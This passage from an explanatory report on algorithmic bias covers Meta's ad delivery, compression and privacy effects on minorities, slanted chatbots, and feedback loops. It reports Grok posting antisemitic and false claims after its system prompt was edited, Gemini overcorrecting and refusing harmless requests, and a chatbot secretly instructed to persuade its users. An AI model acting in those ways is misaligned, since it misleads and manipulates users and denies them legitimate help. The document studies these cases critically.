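If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's recent ad views but only 40% of the views of a particular ad, the variance is 10%, which is half the sum of the 10-point gaps for men and women. Meta's system then raises or lowers the bids to bring the ad's share of views by men closer to their share in the eligible audience. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required 91.7% to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% to meet the same limit by estimated race.

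Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of ads. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the correction on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the correction and always below 10% with it. But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, an outcome known as levelling down, in which the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

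The settlement's terms also left room for evasion. They count views rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many views it gets. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads, which accounted for 78.9% of all views. They did not find that Meta had done this.

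Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it worked much less well. Without the correction, Black users received 60–65% of the views of the hair-product ad. Their share fell to 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, close to the estimated 42% of eligible users who were Black, but only to 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. The researchers tested only one ad, repeated for three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta used a looser standard where the settlement didn't apply.

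The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes when showing job ads and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. A lawyer for one of the complainants told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used data on gender. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the complainants had also reported differences by age.

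France's Défenseur des Droits reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, ruling that Meta's system was a form of indirect discrimination because it treated users differently based on their gender. It gave the company three months to fix the problem. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the decision.

In a Washington, D.C. lawsuit, the Equal Rights Center alleges that Meta disproportionately shows ads for public universities to white users and ads for for-profit colleges to Black users. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, which means that the allegations would be unlawful discrimination if proven. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, answers the relevance defence with a 1950 Supreme Court decision on railway segregation, under which a railway could not refuse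 a Black passenger a service on the grounds that few Black passengers wanted it. Likewise, a low average click rate among women does not justify failing to show a job ad to a woman who wanted the job. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case, but the argument addresses the central issue, which is that Meta's defence concerns groups' average interests, while discrimination law also protects individuals who differ from the average.

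### How an average hides a small group

Even with the right target, a model trained to minimise the average error can work badly for a small group. For example, a model might screen 10,000 people for an illness, including a minority of 500 (5%) who show different symptoms. All the records are correct, and the training program can choose between two rules.

| Wrong diagnoses | Majority (9,500) | Minority (500) | Everyone (10,000) |
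|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 380 (4%) | 200 (40%) | 580 (5.8%) |
| Rule 2 | 665 (7%) | 50 (10%) | 715 (7.15%) |

The average is:

overall error = 0.95 × majority's error + 0.05 × minority's error

The program picks Rule 1, although that rule misdiagnoses two in five members of the minority. In this average, one percentage point of error in the majority counts as much as 19 points in the minority. If the groups were the same size, the averages would be 22% for Rule 1 and 8.5% for Rule 2, and the program would pick Rule 2. Collecting more records from the minority could therefore help, even though nothing was wrong with the old ones. This is partly why researchers have argued publicly over whether to blame data or algorithms.

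But Rule 2 makes 135 more errors in total. A larger model might avoid this trade-off by learning a separate pattern for each group. If it got 4% of the majority and 10% of the minority wrong, it would make 430 errors, fewer than either simple rule.

Compression can undo this advantage. Developers often shrink a finished model to make it run faster or fit on a phone, by deleting some of its internal connections (pruning) or storing its numbers less precisely (quantization). If the shrunken model loses the minority's pattern and reverts to Rule 1, the overall error rises only from 4.3% to 5.8%, but the minority's error rises from 10% to 40%.

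In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues pruned a model that labelled celebrities' hair as blond or not blond. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but errors rose disproportionately for groups that were rare among the blond examples, such as men.

Something similar can happen to language models. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) found that performance generally fell most in languages written in non-Latin scripts. Automatic tests also greatly understated the loss. In Japanese, performance fell by 1.7% on those tests but by 16% when people judged the answers to realistic requests. The size of the loss will differ for newer models and methods, but a developer who checks only an average score, or only English, could still miss it.

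Privacy protection can harm small groups too. In differentially private training, a common method, each person's record adjusts the model slightly, but the program caps the size of each adjustment and adds random noise to hide whether a particular person was in the data. Suppose the maximum adjustment is 1 and the noise is typically around 250. If everyone's record adjusts the model by the maximum, and each group's adjustments all go in one direction, the noise is less than 3% of the combined adjustment from a majority of 9,500 people but half of that from a minority of 500. The cap may also affect the minority more, because a model that still gets their cases wrong needs larger adjustments from their records.

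Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov demonstrated the effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). When they trained a model to classify faces by gender, adding privacy protection reduced its accuracy more for black faces than for white ones, widening an existing gap. This conflict is hard to avoid entirely because differential privacy protects people by limiting how much a model can learn from any few records, and a small group may have only a few.

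### The search for a fairer model that works as well

Developers can reply that all these choices serve legitimate ends. Hospitals have budgets, advertisers want clicks, compression makes models cheaper to run, and privacy protects minorities as well as everyone else. Equal treatment can conflict with these ends. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that when groups respond to an ad at different rates, showing it to them equally reduces its performance, even if the platform predicts everyone's response perfectly.

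That reply is strongest when no other design would achieve the same end with less harm, but often another design might. Models with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups quite differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. In the screening example, one model might misjudge 9% of the majority and 29% of the minority, and another might misjudge 10% of each. Both make 1,000 errors, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

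Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, discuss how a mortgage lender could search for a less discriminatory algorithm, which they define as one that performs comparably to the existing model but has less disparate impact. One way is to keep the same type of model and try many settings. Samad and colleagues propose comparing different types of model first, which they consider a way to start that requires fewer resources. They also report earlier work on mortgage models in which a change to the training method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy.

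The search has no clear stopping point, because the number of possible models is practically unlimited. If a lender says that it looked and found nothing, a critic can always reply that it should have looked further. Whether two models are equally accurate also depends on what they are supposed to predict. The hospital model that predicted illness was clearly worse than the cost model at predicting costs, so a search that required equal accuracy on costs would have rejected it.

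Sometimes a better design is readily available, though. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an ad's budget between groups instead of letting Meta's corrective system adjust the bids. This reached more people in every group and cost the advertiser less than Meta's system did.

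## What happens when a developer tunes a model to slant its answers?

A developer who wants a chatbot to favour one side can start with the system prompt, which takes minutes to edit. Blocking certain questions or answers takes more work, and so does steering the model towards particular websites. Further training is the most expensive option. The developer shows the model many example answers or rewards it for a certain kind of answer. Companies publish little about their training, so most of the public evidence concerns system prompts, and much of it comes from one chatbot, Grok.

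### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that he considered left-leaning. Users of his social network, X, can question Grok in public by tagging its account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several scandals that Grok's answers caused in 2025.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an xAI employee who had worked at OpenAI and thought the change would help. He said Musk had not been involved and xAI had reversed the change.

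In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. According to xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. That month, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

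Over the July holiday weekend, xAI officially changed Grok's instructions, directing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that, in a later reply to a user, Grok described electing more Democrats as "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. On July 8, Grok linked Jewish surnames to extremism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

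xAI blamed a software update, though many people blamed the line about political incorrectness. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, accidentally restored old instructions, and ran for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said its tests had traced the trouble to three instructions. One told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply engagingly, like a human.

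The timing supports this account, although xAI was investigating itself. On July 15, xAI also restored a prompt line allowing politically incorrect answers, which it probably would not have done if it thought that line had caused the posts. If xAI was right, two harmless-looking instructions about style contributed to the antisemitic posts, because a chatbot that mirrors its users' tone will sound like an extremist when extremists write to it.

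Some changes to Grok followed Musk's personal complaints. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised to fix the answer by morning, according to WUSF (2025). The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by testing Grok under system prompts from different dates. It used 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

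The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July prompt it named the left. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant.

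But the leftward third shows that a system prompt gives only imprecise control. It can set a general direction, but how the model applies that to each question depends on everything it learned in training. Musk ran into the same limit. After the July posts, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

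In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users obtained pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google was trying to prevent the kind of skew that DALL-E showed when it drew every hospital chief executive as a man, but the system also applied the correction to historical scenes. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

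### Filters and refusals

A filter outside the model checks questions or answers and blocks those on forbidden subjects. It can suppress an answer completely, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

Chinese chatbots combine filters with training. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users noticed that the company's app sometimes began to answer a politically sensitive question and then replaced the text with a refusal. People who ran the model on their own computers avoided this filter, but the model still often refused such questions or repeated the Chinese government's position, so training must have restricted it too. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing models, asked the model 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and it refused about 85% of them.

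Refusals can also hide a preference. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused, but the underlying models usually answered when Convovo queried them through the developer interface (API) with web search on. The counts come from the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

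| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT recommended the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok recommended the Republican in 66%. The widely reported figures of 97% for the Democrats and 92% for the Republicans are higher because they count only answers that chose one of the two parties.

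OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about the app, but other companies build products on the API. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh also used simple prompts to get around the apps' refusals, and the apps' recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

### The choice of sources

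Both models searched the web before answering, and Grok often found conservative material. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included posts on X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. The results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

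Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In a larger follow-up, Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the follow-up changed two things at once, it can't isolate the effect of search. Still, the two tests suggest that Grok's recommendations depended heavily on what it found online.

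It is less clear whether anyone at xAI intended this. The models chose their own search terms, so training may have shaped those choices. Begeek also reports that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users could not see. An earlier sign of the owner's influence came in July 2025, when Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on immigration, abortion and the Middle East, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

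A developer can go further and produce the sources itself. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is billed as less biased than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

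Posztos attributes the difference to politicians' ideology rather than their party. The more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia therefore exaggerated the differences between politicians instead of shifting every biography in one direction, and it made the biographies of the most liberal politicians more liberal.

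### Further training

Training on examples can change how a model answers, even without a written instruction. It can also reverse earlier training. In 2025, the search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering subjects censored in China and released a version that answered them.

The results depend on the quality of the training examples. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. A developer who trained a model on such replies without checking them would teach it falsehoods along with the intended slant.

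A developer can change the reward to influence answers that no example covers. Anthropic rewards even-handedness, but another company could reward partisan answers. A model can also become slanted without the developer intending it if the reward comes from users' ratings.

Even so, companies that market a model as conservative don't necessarily get one. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation, put more than two dozen political questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the percentages of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

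| Model | Only left-leaning (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 |
| Gab Arya | 50 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

The right-wing social network Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often. The Decoder suggests Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their outputs. On trans rights, Grok took only the right-leaning side, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder considers this a sign of deliberate intervention, though a single topic is weak evidence of that.

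DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which China uses, so its restrictions on Chinese subjects evidently did not make it defend Chinese policy in an American debate.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure slant

OpenAI's test scores answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. In October 2025, the company reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its earlier models. Among those earlier models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The bias that did appear was mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's slant.

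OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT's answers were similar, at most about one political answer in 575 would show signs of bias, which is still a low rate.

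A more serious weakness is that GPT-5 graded answers from GPT-5, so the grading might miss the model's own habits. OpenAI also excluded web search, where Convovo found some of the clearest differences. An October 2025 press article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the test rewards a model for not validating users and does not measure whether it seeks the truth.

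Anthropic most recently reported an even-handedness score of 99% for all three of its Claude 5.5 models, slightly higher than its models scored in 2025. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports finding no published number of question pairs, grading model or margin of error for this result. The site ran its own test with 36 pairs and a grader from outside Anthropic, which judged two of the models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. That is broadly reassuring, but the sample was small.

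The scores in the 2025 comparison between companies are also less comparable than they look. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The choice of grader affected Meta's Llama 4 most. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed even when one of them politely failed to do what the user had asked.

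Outside tests can give very different results from developers' own. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and xAI's came second, although its Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test that year. Both results can be right, because a model can write equally good essays for either party on request and still take the liberal side when someone asks it a direct question.

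The companies also dispute the outside tests. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers in the Washington Post's test, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context than the test's 30-word limit allowed. The limit does make balance harder, but Gemini still presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

### What would a neutral answer be?

These tests give different results partly because people disagree about what a neutral chatbot should do. Some want it to treat both sides equally, which is relatively easy to check and which users seem to like. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. Simply instructing the models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased and more trustworthy.

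Equal treatment can produce odd results, though. When the Washington Post asked models whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so adding them for balance would make an answer worse. Many scholars also argue that a middle position is itself political, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

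Others would put accuracy first, which works for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether second-hand smoke exists. But most political questions also depend on values, as Hall told the Post. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it.

A chatbot can also decline to take sides, as the ChatGPT and Grok apps do when someone asks how to vote. That seems sensible there, but as a general policy it would make chatbots much less useful, and OpenAI's test treats unjustified refusals as a form of bias.

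No single standard covers all these cases. Accuracy should come first on factual questions, while balance is more appropriate where people agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Developers still have to decide which kind of question they face, and partisans often dispute that too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested letting users personalise their chatbots. Hall sees the appeal, because no company would then dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would hear only what they already believe.

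People also disagree about who is responsible for slanted answers. In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that this complaint overlooks Musk, who she says has actually been caught doing it.

### Does a slanted chatbot change people's minds?

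A chatbot that openly tries to persuade people can be quite effective. In a study by Lin and colleagues, conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

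In *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*, Belshaw recounts how Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested chatbots with a partisan bias. Democrats who talked to a Republican-leaning model became more likely to take Republican positions, especially if they had not been warned about the bias, and Republicans moved the other way. Chatbots may be better at weakening people's beliefs than strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots told to strengthen people's views failed to do so, but conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days.

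Experiments like these usually ensure that participants have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

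| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The first row measures change relative to how widely people's attitudes vary. The covert effect was barely statistically significant on this measure, but the 1-point change in support was not distinguishable from zero.

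Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the covert arguments as a result of the experiment. The covert remarks were brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

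Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which is a commercial disadvantage for its developer.

A determined company might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues found. They changed only the system prompt and told the chatbot to be restrained, and further training can make a model more persuasive. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues.

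Another of their experiments more closely resembled a user asking a slanted chatbot about a subject directly. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or instructed to present a more positive view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and a difference of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A slant therefore seems to matter most when users raise the subject themselves.

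People talk to AI models about politics more often around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slanted answer might have more influence there than in a presidential race.

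## How does a biased system generate data that confirm its bias?

Distorted records and skewed design choices can bias a system from the start. A feedback loop can then maintain or worsen the bias, because biased decisions produce records that seem to justify them.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records won't show if it refused some of them by mistake. This is called the selective labels problem.

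Suppose a bank lends in any neighbourhood where it estimates that at least 80% of borrowers repay. In two neighbourhoods, the true repayment rate is 85%. The bank has made 20 loans in each, and borrowers repaid 17 in the first but, by bad luck, only 15 in the second. The bank's estimate for the second neighbourhood is 75%, so it stops lending there, gets no new records, and the estimate stays at 75%.

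If 19 of the 20 borrowers had repaid instead, the estimate would have been 95%. The bank would have kept lending, and later loans would have brought the estimate down towards 85%. The bank therefore corrects errors in a neighbourhood's favour but not errors against it.

Such accidents are more likely with small groups. A neighbourhood with a true repayment rate of 85% has about a 17% chance of falling below the bank's threshold after 20 loans, but about a 2% chance after 200. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the mistake, because the test data also come from loans the bank approved. The bank could find out by lending to some people it would normally refuse, but it would have to bear the cost of any defaults.

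Employers have the same problem because they only see the work of people they hired. So do courts that use predictions of reoffending, because they can only observe whether released prisoners reoffend.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen, and send patrols there. The patrols find crimes, which go into the records that the software uses for its next prediction.

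*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gets another ball of the same colour. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

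Even if the two districts have equal crime rates, patrols may end up split unevenly. The long-run split is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's share will probably stay close to 62%, so the old imbalance persists but doesn't grow on average.

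A difference in crime rates does make the imbalance grow. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in A and an 11% chance on a day in B. B then has 52.4% of the crime (11 out of 21) and should get the same share of the patrols.

| B's share of patrols (%) | Crimes found in A in 1,000 days | Crimes found in B in 1,000 days | B's share of new records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 52.4 |
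| 52.4 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| 75 | 25 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 99 | 90.8 |

With equal patrols, the new records are accurate. But they increase B's share of the patrols, and from then on the records exaggerate B's share of the crime. The reason is that the records reflect both the crime rates and the patrols:

crimes found in B ÷ crimes found in A = 1.1 × (patrols in B ÷ patrols in A)

B's share of new records is therefore always higher than its current share of patrols, and the split of patrols doesn't settle until B gets all of them. Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens with probability 1.

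The proof concerns the long run, however, and the shift can be slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the officer finds crimes at the average rates, B's share takes roughly 370 years to reach even 60%. The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software relies mainly on recent records.

Both conditions held when Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California. The districts had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, based on estimates of drug use, and each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days its share converged to 100%.

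Crimes that residents report can restrain the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and police discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, close to its 56.7% share of crime. But reports are often skewed by area and type of crime. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program used in Los Angeles and other US cities, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

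One correction is to discard a larger share of the crime records from heavily patrolled districts. If district A gets 90% of the patrols and district B gets 10%, the police keep each record of a crime discovered in A with a probability of 10% and each one from B with a probability of 90%. The imbalance cancels out, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and the remaining records reflect the crime rates. Giving less weight to records from more heavily patrolled districts would achieve the same without discarding data.

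The police can apply this correction without changing the software. In the PredPol simulations, the predictions still fluctuated after the correction, but around the right values. The correction assumes, however, that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers stop and search more people per patrol in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

These results come from simulations, and evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could bias in the software's original data. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to track patrols and recorded crime over time and compare them with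 an independent measure, such as a survey of victims.

### Five kinds of loop

Lending and policing show one way decisions affect later data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
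| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news articles shift readers' opinions |
| Feature | What the system observes about people | A borrower gets a loan, repays it and earns a higher credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A lender charges a seemingly risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
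| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer learns only about the people it hired |

An outcome loop can be especially hard to notice because no records are missing and every label is correct. Suppose 10% of a group would default at the normal interest rate and 15% at a higher one. A lender wrongly predicts that 15% would default at the normal rate, so it charges the higher rate, and 15% default. The prediction looks perfectly calibrated, although the higher rate caused a third of the defaults.

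People can also respond strategically to the system. For example, an applicant may open several credit lines to improve her score, which changes what the lender observes but not her ability to repay.

Feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that initially underestimated one group's interest in a video. As the platform recorded what people clicked, its estimates improved and the bias disappeared, because the clicks provided independent evidence of the users' interests. In another version, the recommendations changed those interests and therefore shaped the new data, and the gap between the groups widened.

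### Popularity in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest songs, videos or products, are prone to a popularity loop. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) explain in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that only recommended items get user feedback, which the system then uses for retraining.

Suppose a music service recommends whichever of two songs has more plays. Listeners would like both songs equally, but the first starts with 11 plays and the second with 10. Every day 1,000 people see the recommendation, and 100 of them play the recommended song. A week later, the first song has 711 plays and the second still has 10. The service now seems to have strong evidence that people prefer the first song.

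Dividing each song's plays by the number of times the service recommended it would be fairer, much like the correction for patrols. But this works only if the service sometimes recommends the second song. Similarly, no correction can reveal the crime rate in a district where police never go.

It is unclear how well most remedies work over time. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods without updating the model. They found 24 studies that tested a remedy over repeated rounds, but more than half of those measured only performance, such as clicks, not fairness.

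### When a model trains on its own output

A generative model can learn from its own output because people post that output online, where developers collect training data. The problem arose early in machine translation. Google researchers worried that their model would learn from its own translations, so they began to watermark them.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a condition under which this kind of training can't amplify a bias indefinitely. They imagine photographs of women in health care that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer will exaggerate that majority, as with the unclear photographs of cooks, and its labels will skew the next training set further towards "nurse". A model that samples its answers in the original proportions will keep the share of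 "nurse" labels roughly the same.

Their condition is that each model's output must be nearly as biased as its training data, and no more than a small amount δ away. This must hold whatever data the loop produces, and δ must not grow as the dataset gets larger. If people add m new examples per round and the model adds k, the total amplification can never exceed:

((m + k) ÷ m) × δ

For example, suppose 80% of new examples come from the model and δ is 1 percentage point. The limit is then 5 points. At that limit, new data are 4 points too biased on average, because only 80% of them come from the model, and the next model adds 1 point, returning the bias to 5. If people add no new examples, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

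Taori and Hashimoto's experiments fit this account. They trained one model on pictures of animals and objects, half of which showed dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, its share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds.

The result was very different for photographs of everyday activities in which women were the majority. Women made up 70% of the people in the original data, but the first model answered "woman" 90% of the time. With this gap of 20 points, the formula allows an increase of 100 points, so it doesn't effectively limit the bias. After 16 rounds, the model answered "woman" 97% of the time. For activities in which men were the majority, it answered "man" more often than before.

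The researchers also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences over 13 rounds. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. The search method also made the texts less toxic, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data. A loop can therefore strengthen or weaken a trait, depending on how the model differs from its training data.

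### A news model that drifted to the right

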